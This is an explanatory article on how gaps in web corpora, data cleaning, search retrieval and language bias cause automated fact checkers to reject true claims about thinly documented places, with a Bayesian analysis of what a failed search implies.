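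Events also entered the database sooner in democracies, in countries with internet access, and where governments censored the media less. Delays were longer in countries that hold elections under authoritarian rule than in closed autocracies. But they were longer, not shorter, where journalists censored themselves less. Razakason and colleagues suggest that heavy self-censorship may keep some events out of the news entirely, so those events never enter the database and have no delay to measure.

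ACLED's data alone cannot show how many events are missing in each region. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) found that East Africa has the most recorded events, even per person, while Southern Africa has few. Countries with more people have more recorded events (a correlation of 0.59). Either more violence or better reporting would produce these patterns. The Afghan study measured a reporting gap directly, but for most other places the gap is inferred from cases like that one.

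### The web by country and language

Common Crawl's main archive contains all kinds of pages, and many developers use it to train models or build search collections. The organisation sorts pages by the ending of the web address, so .ke counts as Africa and .br as South America. The table gives each region's share of the archive for 2019 and the first months of 2026.

| Ending of the web address | Share of pages, 2019 | Share of pages, 2026 |
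|---|---|---|
| European | 27.99% | 29.70% |
| Asian | 6.62% | 8.89% |
| South American | 2.04% | 2.97% |
| North American | 1.36% | 1.59% |
| Oceanian | 1.65% | 1.48% |
| African | 0.48% | 0.61% |
| .com and .net | 50.19% | 44.95% |
| All others (.org, .edu and so on) | 9.68% | 9.82% |

Africa has about twice Europe's population, so sites with European endings had roughly a hundred times as many pages per person as those with African ones. The real gap is probably smaller, because many African businesses and newspapers use .com. This effect can be large. The North American figure is low because most American sites use .com, .org and other endings that the table cannot place. As with news outlets, an address is a better guide to who publishes a page than to what is on it.

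Common Crawl counts HTML pages by their main language, which it identifies with CLD2, a program that recognises 160 languages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) puts Portuguese at about 2% of pages in an average crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, relays the official August 2026 statistics for smaller languages and lists 122 language codes below 0.1%. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, had 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, had 0.0046%. Portuguese has roughly four times as many speakers as Gujarati but about 160 times as many pages. The 1.7 billion in the report's title is a rough estimate, since the report has sourced speaker numbers for only seven of the codes.

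A language's share of the web depends heavily on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.6% of websites in February 2026, while OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for about 20% of web pages. OBDILCI also estimates that Hindi accounts for 3.77% of pages on the whole web but only 0.75% of those on the million most visited sites. If these estimates are right, much of the Hindi web is on sites with few visitors.

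A corpus can cover a place well even if only a small share of the text is in the language people speak there. English-language newspapers report on the state of Gujarat, for example, and a checker can use them. The shortage of text in the local language matters most for facts that only local sources record, such as market days.

Cleaned versions of Common Crawl show similar differences. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that all African languages together made up less than 0.5% of one large multilingual collection. The amount of text also varies widely among African languages. According to *AfriqueLLM* (2026), the web collection FineWeb2 has 2.46 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Afrikaans, 1.05 billion of Swahili and 0.40 billion of Amharic. Amharic has several times as many native speakers as Afrikaans but about a sixth as much text.

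### The 0.2% figure for South America

In an audit of text, video and speech datasets, Almeida and colleagues write that "South American-originated data is less than 0.2% on average." This is much lower than the 2.97% in the table because the two figures measure different things.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audits 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024 and records where the organisations that created them have their headquarters. Organisations in Africa or South America accounted for under 0.2% of the text tokens, and for under 0.2% of the hours of speech and of video. North American and European organisations accounted for 93% of the text. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country contributes equally and close to 1 when a single country contributes nearly everything, was 0.92 for text and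 had not improved significantly since 2013.

The 0.2% therefore describes where datasets are built, not how much information they contain about South America. If a Californian laboratory compiled a million questions about Brazilian towns, the audit would count them as North American. The text part of the audit also leaves out the web crawls from which models learn most of their facts. It covers datasets used later in training to teach models to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Checkers do not normally search these datasets for evidence. The audit is good evidence about who shapes the models, but it does not measure how often a checker will find a page about a town in Bolivia.

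### What cleaning removes

Developers rarely use a raw crawl. They extract the main text of each page, label its language, drop duplicates and apply rules meant to remove junk. A page about a small town can disappear at any of these steps.

Language labelling is less reliable than the usual tests suggest. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked speakers of 109 languages and dialects to label lines of web text by language, then tested eight labelling programs on those lines. They scored the programs with F1, which combines the share of a language's lines that a program finds with the share of its labels that are correct (100 is perfect). GlotLID, the program that covers the most languages, averaged 94.2 on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences, but only 60.4 on the web text. Some of the drop may reflect a different mix of languages. However,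 the researchers used existing labelling programs to help find the web text, so languages that these programs cannot recognise hardly appear in it, and real accuracy may well be lower.

If a Javanese page is wrongly labelled as Indonesian, a developer looking for Javanese text will not find it, and a developer cleaning the Indonesian text may discard it as badly written Indonesian. In the news index, Lazzaroni and colleagues found 8,035 Javanese articles with the labelling program GlotLID and 49,112 with a newer one, CommonLingua. For Eastern Mari, a language of Russia, the counts were 6,612 and 66,556. CommonLingua may have mislabelled some of the extra articles, but someone who relied only on GlotLID could miss most of the Javanese news.

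The junk rules come next, and they filter pages by features such as length, punctuation and the number of very common words. The English versions count words like "the" and "of", so they would remove nearly everything in Gujarati unless someone wrote a Gujarati list. When Almeida and colleagues tried two well-known sets of rules on Portuguese pages, one removed about 20% of the documents and the other about 43%. A notice that says only "Cattle market, Thursdays from six" would probably fail a length rule in any language.

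Almeida and colleagues tested only one language, so their result does not show that Portuguese loses more text than English. The clearest comparison between languages comes from Wikipedia, where the near-duplicate filter described earlier removed far more from some editions than from others. For the wider web, we can reasonably infer unequal losses from the labelling errors and from rules that developers designed mainly for English.

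Cleaning a corpus affects what models learn in training and what a checker can find when it searches a fixed collection. A checker that uses a live search engine depends instead on that engine's own index and selection rules.

### Paper, scans and speech

Web crawls miss records that were never put online. Many governments publish laws, land notices and appointments in an official gazette, and older issues often exist only on paper in a ministry or a national library. A town council may keep its minutes only in a binder. The best evidence for the chatbot's claim that the market is held on Thursdays may be a 1987 by-law recorded in that binder, where a search engine cannot find it.

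A record can be online and still be hard to find. A scanned court ruling is a picture of text, so a word search will miss it until software converts the picture into characters. That conversion is harder with faded print, handwriting and scripts the software has had little training on. Common Crawl notes that its crawls are overwhelmingly HTML pages, with only a small percentage of other formats, so a checker that relies on these crawls will miss many meeting minutes and rulings that exist online only as PDF files.

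Radio is an important source of local news in many places with few newspapers, but a broadcast can't be searched unless someone records and transcribes it. Speech recognition could transcribe broadcasts cheaply, but it needs training recordings in the right language. The 95 public speech datasets that Longpre and colleagues examined cover 260 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

Oral testimony can include events that written sources miss. In a study reviewed by Razakason and colleagues, Davenport and Ball compared three records of political killings in Guatemala between 1977 and 1995. Newspapers concentrated on cities, which reporters could reach easily, and under-reported violence in the countryside. Human-rights organisations emphasised events with many victims. Eyewitness interviews mostly described rural violence. A checker with only the newspapers would have failed to confirm many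 true accounts from villages. Those accounts became available as evidence only because someone went there and wrote them down.

The Guatemalan comparison measures a gap for one country and one kind of event. Poorer countries presumably have a larger share of their gazettes, council minutes and radio offline, because scanning and cataloguing cost money. There are exceptions, since a small council in a rich country can lack a digital archive and a donor can help a poor country put all its laws online.

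### Paywalls, dead links and blocked crawlers

Other documents are online but inaccessible to the checker. The *Infini-News* index contains no paywalled articles. Commercial archives such as Factiva license some of that material, but they are expensive and cover far fewer languages. Factiva has 31, while the open archive has at least 10,000 articles in each of 166 languages, according to GlotLID. If a district's only newspaper charges for access, a checker without a subscription cannot look up the market days that the paper's readers can find there.

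Pages also vanish when outlets close, move their websites or delete old stories. Lazzaroni and colleagues point out that copies saved at publication avoid this problem, while a search years later runs into dead links. How long a fact remains checkable can therefore depend on whether anyone archived the page. Articles from a small paper without a news feed are at a disadvantage here too, because the crawler that could have saved them never found them.

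Publishers can also turn crawlers away through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may copy. Many news sites tightened their rules after OpenAI and Google announced new controls for AI crawlers in August and September 2023, and some also excluded Common Crawl. The news archive had peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022, and its monthly volume dropped noticeably from mid-2023. Lazzaroni and colleagues think the tighter rules and the drop may be connected, but they do not claim to have shown it because they did not check which sites had blocked the crawler. Publishers can set different rules for each crawler, so a news site can block Common Crawl and still appear in Google Search.

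The regional effect of blocking is harder to establish. Large publishers in rich countries have the most to gain from selling their archives to AI companies, so they may block crawlers more often. That would narrow the gap between regions in open collections, but only by removing evidence from the better-covered regions. Blocking may also remove more pages from careful outlets than from others, which would raise the others' share. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb, an English collection made from Common Crawl. In a 2013 crawl, 61.2% of these pages came from state outlets it classed as independent and 38.6% from ones it classed as controlled. In a crawl from late 2024, the shares were 15.4% and 82.6%.

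State media's share of all pages fell from about 0.4% to 0.2% over the same period, so controlled outlets roughly kept their place in the collection while independent ones nearly disappeared. Blocking cannot explain all of this, because controlled outlets already supplied about 60% of state-media pages in 2018. It may have contributed to the later rise in that figure, from about 60% in early 2021 to over 80% in 2024.

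Some changes in a crawl have little to do with publishers. In Common Crawl's figures, the share of pages with British addresses fell from 2.38% in 2021 to 0.77% in 2023, then returned to 2.09% in 2024. The shares for Brazilian and Australian addresses dipped in the same way. Many sites in all three countries use two-part endings such as .co.uk or .com.br, so a change in how the crawler handled such addresses seems more likely than a real loss of pages. A checker that relied on the 2023 crawls would still have found less evidence about British and Brazilian towns than one that used the 2021 or 2024 crawls.

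## How search misses documents that exist

Suppose the regional paper did publish the market days online, and a search engine indexed the page. The checker may still miss the page because the query uses different words or because too many other pages rank higher. It then returns "not enough evidence", the same verdict it would give if nobody had written about the market, but here a better search could correct it.

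### Telling a missing document from a missed one

The clearest way to test whether search misses documents is to look for one that the tester knows is in the pool. If a reasonable query doesn't return it, search has failed. A tester who has no such document can repeat the search with another spelling, in the local language or with a longer list of results. If a repeat search finds a relevant document, the first search missed it. Repeated failures suggest that the pool has no relevant document but don't prove it, since all the queries may share a weakness.

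*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested search methods on a pool of 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia. On 500 questions about rare subjects, every method scored zero. On more ordinary questions, the best method put the answer in its top five results 16.3% of the time. Better search would not have helped much, because the other 98% of the encyclopedia was missing from the pool.

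### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search relies on an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. When a query arrives, the program looks up its words and scores the documents on those lists. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each query word t in a document d:

score = Σ idf(t) × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × length of d ÷ average length))

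Here f is the number of times t appears in d, and idf(t) is larger when fewer documents contain t. The constant k limits the benefit of repeating a word, and b sets the penalty for long documents. A match on a rare place name therefore adds a lot to a document's score, which helps searches about the market town. But a document that shares no words with the query scores zero, so a search for "cattle market" misses a page that only mentions a "livestock fair".

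Embedding search can make that connection. An encoder, which is a language model trained for the purpose, turns each passage of perhaps 100 words into a vector, a list of often about a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The program encodes the query in the same way and ranks passages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

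Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that processes the query together with each of the top 20 or 50 passages and passes only about five to the checker.

Most of the experiments below use open retrievers such as BGE-M3, whose parts researchers can inspect. Commercial search engines combine several methods with other signals and don't publish how, so each failure may be larger or smaller there.

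### Names that don't match

Small places often have several spellings, and each search method handles a different kind of variation. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) points out that embeddings place "OKC" near "Oklahoma City" but may not place the misspelling "Montegomery" near "Montgomery". A search on short runs of letters matches the misspelling but may miss the abbreviation. Using both methods helped mainly with short names. For place names without a country or region, using embeddings alone lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

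Search can miss a document that spells a name differently from the query, and the problem can be worse when the name sits inside a longer text. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that "esteban gomez" in a query failed to match "estevao gomes" in a document. In a controlled test with 250 queries, embedding retrievers gave higher scores to documents that used the query's exact form of a name. In *How You Ask Matters!* (2026), spelling errors in one set of questions lowered the accuracy of a Llama model that searched with embeddings from 37.6% to 23.0%. Some of that loss may come from the model misreading the questions.

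Search can miss nearly all the relevant documents when a query is written in a different script from them. Many people type Russian, Greek or Arabic in Latin letters because it is easier on their keyboards. In *Lost in Transliteration*, Chari, Ounis and MacAvaney (2025) converted Chinese and Russian queries into Latin letters and left the documents as they were. They scored the search model BGE-M3 on how near the top of its results the first relevant document appeared, and its score fell by 97% for Chinese and 49% for Russian. For Chinese, the top 1,000 results contained 5.5% of the relevant documents, down from 89.4% with the original queries.

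Training on an even mix of native and Latin-letter queries nearly closed the Russian gap and recovered more than half of the Chinese score. But on a different collection, the Chinese gain was small, and results for native-script queries got worse in both languages. The test is also harsher than most checks because it converted whole queries to Latin letters, whereas a check is more likely to involve a single foreign name in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

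A checker can find the right document and still fail to confirm a claim if it can't tell that two names belong to one person. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave models pairs of names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and asked whether they meant the same person. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. It rejected nearly all false pairs in both scripts. Adding a single constant to its scores corrected most of the error, so the scores already contained much of the information needed, but the threshold for accepting a pair was too high. In the formula for the confirmation rate, this loss belongs to reading, the last factor, rather than to retrieval.

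Rare names can be hard to search for even when everyone spells them the same way. Embedding retrievers summarise a whole passage in a single vector, which, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), often captures that the passage concerns a place but not which place. An inverted index avoids this problem by matching the exact name. In *RPDR* (2026), BM25 beat every standard embedding retriever on questions about the rarest subjects, while the embedding retrievers did better on the others. An embedding retriever given extra training on suitable examples beat BM25 on the rare subjects too.

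Two other biases in embedding retrievers make the cattle market harder to find. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) found that they favour answers already encoded in the underlying language model, which tend to be well known rather than rare or recent. A query about the largest market in the district might return pages about a famous market elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that both open and commercial embedding models do worse when the relevant fact comes late in a passage, so they are likely to miss a closing sentence about market days on a page about the railway. BM25, which ignores word order, was unaffected.

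### Documents in another language

The best page on a topic may be in a language that neither the user nor the checker uses. Keyword search matches words, so it mostly returns documents in the query's language, as *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) confirmed. Multilingual embeddings, which are designed to match text across languages, reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that one popular model, multilingual-E5, favoured the query's language almost as strongly as the keyword method BM25 did.

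Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, measured the loss in a pool of documents where they knew where every answer was. They took 390 laws that the United Arab Emirates publishes in both English and Arabic, and randomly kept one version of each. They generated about 1,600 questions, also in randomly chosen languages. The table shows how often a passage with the answer appeared in the top 20 results.

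| Question | Document | BGE-M3 | Multilingual-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% |
| English | English | 86% | 88% |

Every answer was in the pool, so the losses are failures of search. When Amiraz and colleagues restricted the search to the language of the right document, the differences between rows nearly vanished. The retrievers could match an English question with an Arabic law, but English passages crowded it out of the mixed list. One fix, which is easy with two languages but much harder with fifty, is to take ten passages from each language. This raised overall retrieval by 3 to 5 percentage points for BGE-M3 and by about 20 for multilingual-E5.

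It is less clear that retrievers favour English itself. English tends to come out ahead in studies that measure language preference, such as *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025). Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* that this mostly reflects where the evidence is. The usual test questions come from English-speaking users, and translators then put them into other languages, so most of the answers are in English Wikipedia.

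The English advantage largely disappeared after a statistical adjustment for where the evidence was and how large each edition was. Park and colleagues conclude that retrievers actually favour documents in the query's own language. Their figures only partly support this, because same-language pairs scored highest for only four of the eight query languages. They also found that, for several languages, about a fifth of the questions tied to a local culture had evidence only in the local Wikipedia. A checker that translates every claim into English before searching could easily miss those answers.

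Rerankers can then discard foreign-language evidence that the first search found. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, retrieved 50 passages per question from Wikipedia editions in 13 languages and used a reranker to select five. Most of the five were in English or the query's language (the paper gives both "around 60%" and "more than 70%"). When the researchers generated a separate answer from each language's passages and counted only the best one, scores rose by 12.9 to 20 points. This gain is a generous upper bound, since picking the best of many answers would raise scores even with an unbiased reranker. Still, the useful passage was often among the 50 but missing from the five. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found a similar preference at the next step, when models choose which documents to cite.

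A preference for the query's language can be useful when the same content exists in both languages. *MLAIRE* (2026) notes that users want results they can read, and that models answer more accurately from a passage in the question's language than from an English one with the same meaning. But if the only page about the market is in the local language and the query isn't, the same preference leads to a false rejection. *SHIFT* (2026) reduces the bias without retraining the retriever, by subtracting from each document's vector a component that represents its language.

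### The Bengali retriever test

The Arabic and English experiment used questions about laws, while Kim, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, tested retrieval for the kind of check described at the start. They machine-translated FActScore's English facts and Wikipedia passages into eight languages, so that every language had the same evidence. A multilingual retriever then returned five passages for each fact. Recall@5 is the share of the original English retriever's five passages that the multilingual retriever also returned. It was 67.7% in English, between 61.5% and 66.1% in seven other languages, and 51.2% in Bengali.

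These numbers measure agreement with the English retriever, whose choices are a stand-in for relevance, so they don't show that the multilingual retriever missed half of the Bengali evidence. Even in English, it left out about a third of those choices. The 16.5-point drop from English to Bengali is more informative, although poor machine translation may explain part of it. The drop was larger for the passage that the English retriever had ranked first, which the multilingual retriever included in its five 85.8% of the time in English and 51.8% in Bengali. The task was also easy, since all the passages were about the right person.

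A second experiment shows how such misses affect verdicts. Kim and colleagues used Gemini Pro to check biographies written in Bengali, and compared its verdicts with those of native speakers who could search the whole internet. When the checker read 20 Wikipedia passages instead of 8, its accuracy on Gemini's biographies rose from 60.6% to 69.1%. False rejections fell from 38.8% to 30.2% of all facts, and false acceptances barely changed. Accuracy in Spanish and Arabic rose by only two or three points. Much of the remaining error in Bengali came from information missing from the pool, since native speakers who could use only the Bengali Wikipedia page reached just 74.1% accuracy. The models are now old, and newer ones probably retrieve Bengali text better.

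### Why international sites come first

Web search engines rank pages partly by links from other websites, and a United Nations agency gets many more of these than a district health office. This should push local pages down the results, but outsiders can't easily measure by how much.

The citations in AI answers fit that pattern. In an analysis carried by allAfrica (2026), Hezron Ochiel examined 1,083 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity gave when answering humanitarian questions about ten African countries. Only 5.5% of the citations were to organisations based in the country in question, and 68.8% were to UN agencies or other multilateral bodies. Five organisations, led by UNICEF, received 40.3% of all citations. Kenyan organisations accounted for 31 of the 60 local citations, and none of the 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo was to a Congolese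 organisation. Whitehead (2026), in *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?*, adds that 28 of the 33 answers that cited a local source also cited a UN source.

Ochiel did not count how many suitable local sources existed for each question, so the index can't distinguish a lack of sources from a failure to find them. All the questions were in English, which puts French-language Congolese sources at a disadvantage, and some assistants did not show all their citations. Ochiel lists website authority as one of several possible causes. Kenya's lead may be partly due to the many humanitarian organisations with regional offices in Nairobi.

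The index also does not show that the answers were wrong. A UN report on a cholera outbreak may be accurate, and its figures may come from local clinics or newspapers, but the report is unlikely to help with local details such as market days.

### Predicting which names a retriever will miss

Developers normally discover misses only after they have test questions with known answers, and few such questions concern small places. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, try to predict the misses from the embeddings themselves. They started with a random sample of people, places and things from Wikidata that have English Wikipedia pages. Each one has related entries in Wikidata, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church. The method uses each related entry as a query and checks whether the retriever places the church in the top k results, against a pool of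 unrelated subjects. The retrieval probability score is then:

RPS = (related queries that return the subject in the top k) ÷ (all its related queries)

With 800 candidates and k set to 50, random ranking would score about 0.06. Contriever, a widely used retriever, averaged only about 0.11. These queries describe a related subject without naming the target. A checker looking for the market town would normally include its name, which makes the task easier.

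Subjects with low scores cluster in certain regions of the embedding space, so a small program can learn to recognise them. Taghavi and colleagues trained such programs for eight retrievers to predict a subject's score from its vector alone. The predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.64 to 0.78 and put subjects in the right band (low, middle or high) 66% to 80% of the time. A developer could use these programs to flag names at risk before anyone runs a search.

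To help retrievers with the flagged names, the method then looks up two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia by keyword for each name and adds copies of the document with that text attached. This raised ranking scores on three difficult benchmarks by 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points out of 100, averaged over the eight retrievers. On part of one benchmark, adding text for only the flagged names worked best. BGE-M3 scored 10.4 without the additions, 10.9 with random text, 12.6 with text for every name and 13.9 with text for only the flagged names.

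The repair works only if an encyclopedia describes the subject. If the market town has no English Wikipedia page, a keyword lookup may return nothing useful, or may return text about a similarly named town. Taghavi and colleagues also trained and tested their predictors on subjects that have pages, so their accuracy for more obscure ones is unknown.

### Auditing a search without an answer key

Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) at the bank JPMorgan Chase designed *Re:CAP* to find relevant documents that a working system has missed, in collections too large for anyone to label every relevant document. The system under audit first retrieves documents and writes an answer. A language model then lists the topics those documents cover and writes five questions about topics that seem to be missing. Each question must repeat a name, number or date from the original question or answer, which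 keeps it on the subject. The same retriever searches again with these questions, and another model judges whether each new document adds a topic, repeats one or is irrelevant. The process repeats until nothing new turns up, or for three rounds by default.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known relevant documents. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Re:CAP found 90.1% of the relevant documents after examining about 238 candidates per question. An ordinary search that combined keywords and embeddings found 77.2% in its top 500 results. When the researchers deliberately removed relevant documents from the initial results, the audit recovered at least 98% of them.

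Extra documents are useful only if they contain something new, so the researchers checked 123 documents that Re:CAP had found and that did not appear in the top 500 results of keyword, embedding or combined search. Three people compared each document with the system's original answer and judged, by majority vote, that 78.9% added relevant information.

When the relevant documents aren't already known, the audit gives only a rough signal. It counts missing topics and, as expected, found more for keyword search than for combined search. But the average difference was 0.28 topics per question, and the count varied by about 0.19 from one run to the next. A developer could use the audit to notice a large decline in search quality, but not to estimate what share of documents the retriever misses. It also takes 250 to 500 model calls and costs roughly $0.59 to $2.05 per question, so it suits occasional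 samples better than routine checks.

Joshi and colleagues state that Re:CAP measures "retrieval gaps, not corpus gaps", so it can't show that nobody wrote about the market. They tested it only in English and did not examine geographic bias. Such bias is plausible because the method relies on a language model to predict which topics are missing, and those predictions may be least accurate for the places least covered in its training data.

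## What a failed search says about a claim

When a checker finds nothing about the Thursday market, how it should treat the claim depends on how likely the claim is to be true given the failed search. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives this probability from three numbers: the share of the model's claims that are true (t), the confirmation rate (c), and the share of false claims for which the checker finds spurious support (s).

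### Bayes' rule for an unsupported claim

For now, "unsupported" means anything that the checker does not mark as supported, as in FActScore. Of all the claims, a share t × (1 − c) is true but unsupported, and a share (1 − t) × (1 − s) is false and unsupported. The chance that an unsupported claim is true is therefore:

P(true | unsupported) = t × (1 − c) ÷ [t × (1 − c) + (1 − t) × (1 − s)]

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about a well-covered city and 1,000 about a thinly covered district. In each set, 80% of the claims are true, and the checker wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones. The sets differ only in the share of true claims that the checker confirms.

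| | City | District |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rate | 90% | 40% |
| True claims, supported | 720 | 320 |
| True claims, unsupported | 80 | 480 |
| False claims, supported | 4 | 4 |
| False claims, unsupported | 196 | 196 |
| Chance that an unsupported claim is true | 29% | 71% |
| Chance that a supported claim is true | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Measured factuality score | 72% | 32% |

A failed search is strong evidence against a claim about the city, because it cuts the chance that the claim is true from 80% to 29%. For a claim about the district, it cuts the chance only to 71%. An editor who deleted every unsupported claim about the district would remove 480 true statements along with 196 false ones.

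In terms of odds, the same rule is that a failed search multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − c) ÷ (1 − s), which is about 0.1 in the city and 0.6 in the district. In the thinly documented town, where the confirmation rate is 22%, the factor is 0.8, so a failed search lowers the probability that a claim is true from 80% to 76%. With these values of t and s, a claim is still more likely to be true than false after a failed search whenever the confirmation rate is below about 75%.

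A "supported" verdict is almost as reliable in the district as in the city, assuming spurious support is equally rare in both places. That assumption may not hold where the few sources are poor.

The model is also probably less accurate about the district than about the better-documented place, since models tend to make more errors on subjects with little written about them. If only half of its claims about the district were true, a claim the search failed to support would have a 38% chance of being true. But the chance was already 50% before the search, so most of the doubt comes from the model's error rate rather than from the missing documents.

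A checker can do better by separating the claims it refutes from those it finds no evidence about. Suppose it refutes 100 of the 200 false claims about the city but only 20 of the false claims about the district, where fewer documents are available to contradict them. A claim marked "not enough evidence" then has a 45% chance of being true if it is about the city and a 73% chance if it is about the district. The separate verdict raises the city figure substantially, from 29% to 45%, but barely changes the district figure.

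### "I would have heard about it by now"

People often draw correct conclusions from a lack of reports. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because if it were true she would have heard about it from the *New York Times* or another newspaper.

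The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this reasoning in a 2010 book and in the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He calls a belief formed this way coverage-supported, and gives five conditions that together make it reliable enough to count as knowledge, provided that it is true, and not just by luck. The table applies these conditions to a checker that has found nothing about the cattle market.

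| Condition | What it requires | The cattle market |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Someone is disposed to report on such matters | Perhaps a regional paper, perhaps nobody |
| Reliable coverage | The source reliably finds and publishes such facts | Fails if the paper lists only the larger markets |
| Sufficient interval | The source has had time to find out and report | Holds for an old market, but not for a day that changed last week |
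| Silence | No report has reached the person | Holds, since the search found nothing |
| Receptivity | A report would have reached the person if one existed | Fails if the page is not indexed or the search misses it |

A failed search establishes only silence, meaning that no report was found. The first three conditions correspond roughly to coverage, which is the first factor in the confirmation rate. Receptivity corresponds to indexing, retrieval and reading. If any of these conditions fails for information about market days, finding nothing is a poor reason to conclude that there is no market.

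In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) use Goldberg's account to defend the often-rejected slogan that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Their version applies where a source covers a subject so well that, for a high proportion of claims, it provides evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. In such a domain, they argue, lacking good evidence for a claim can justify believing it is false.

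By Bayes' rule, a failed search lowers the probability of a claim if the checker confirms true claims more often than false ones. But the drop may be only from 80% to 76%, which is too small to be of much practical use.

Pedersen and Kallestrup also agree with another philosopher, Axel Gelfert, that evidence must spread beyond the source that first has it. For example, a global news agency relies on reporters in the field, and national agencies rely on the global one. Similarly, the days of a cattle market must get from a noticeboard into a search index before a search can find them.

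The confirmation rate therefore has to match the kind of claim as well as the place. Suppose the chatbot had also written that a flood killed 3,000 people in the market town last year. News of a disaster that large would almost certainly have reached the web, so the confirmation rate for such a claim might be 99%. A failed search would then cut the claim's chance of being true from 80% to 4%. A checker that used the district's average rate of 40% for every claim would put that chance at 71%.

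Gaps of this kind can exist in a large city with a daily newspaper. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives another example, in which Jim, a white factory worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, hears that the police keep stopping black drivers in a colleague's neighbourhood for no good reason. The claim is true, but Jim rejects it because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press* if it were. The paper argues, in Goldberg's terms, that prejudice undermines reliable coverage by making news organisations less likely to uncover and report such treatment, and that the structure of an unjust society undermines receptivity by making the reports that do appear less likely to reach people like Jim.

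These are invented cases in a philosophical argument, so they don't measure how often such gaps occur. They show that a person can reason as Victoria does and be wrong because of a gap they can't see. Goldberg holds that a coverage-supported belief is justified only if the person is sensitive to the social conditions that make good coverage likely. An automated checker that receives only a claim and a handful of passages has little information about those conditions. Unless a developer gives it an estimate of how well the evidence pool covers market days, it will treat finding no mention of a market day the same as finding no mention of a war.

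### One Wikipedia page compared with the internet

Real data show a similar gap to the one between the 72% and 32% scores. In the study that tested Bengali retrieval, Kim and colleagues also examined how much a factuality score depends on the source of evidence. They used biographies that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro wrote in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, covering 32 people per language. Some of the people were known internationally and others only locally, and each group included popular and unpopular figures. Native speakers checked every fact against either a single Wikipedia page in their language or the whole internet. The table shows the share of facts they found support for.

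| Language | Model | One Wikipedia page | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.3% |
| Spanish | Gemini Pro | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 81.9% | 90.5% |
| Arabic | Gemini Pro | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 61.2% | 97.5% |
| Bengali | Gemini Pro | 57.8% | 82.0% |

With Wikipedia as the source, GPT-4's measured accuracy is 27 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish. With the internet as the source, that difference disappears, and Gemini Pro's Spanish and Bengali scores also come within a point of each other. The Arabic scores stay lower, so better evidence doesn't remove every difference between languages.

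Searching more of the Bengali Wikipedia would probably not have closed the gap. On a larger set of biographies, annotators found support for 74.5% of GPT-4's Bengali facts when they could use the entire edition, and for 72.0% when they used only the person's own page. The English page was a better source than the Bengali one for all four groups of people, including those known only locally, but in Spanish and Arabic the native edition was the better source for people who were popular locally.

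Kim and colleagues built an automated fact checker on Gemini Pro. With eight Wikipedia passages as evidence, it falsely rejected 44.7% of all the facts in GPT-4's Bengali biographies and falsely accepted 0.2%. The published figures imply that it confirmed 54% of the true facts, while a human with the Wikipedia page confirmed about 62%. In Spanish, the checker confirmed 74% and the human about 90%. Most of the checker's failures to confirm true facts in Bengali therefore came from the limits of the Wikipedia page, while in Spanish more of them came from the program's searching and reading.

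In the same data, 95% of the Bengali facts from GPT-4 that the automated checker marked "unsupported" were true by the internet-based labels, as were 69% of those from Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro's figure is close to the 71% in the invented district. GPT-4's is higher because almost everything it wrote in these biographies was true, so the checker had few false facts to reject.

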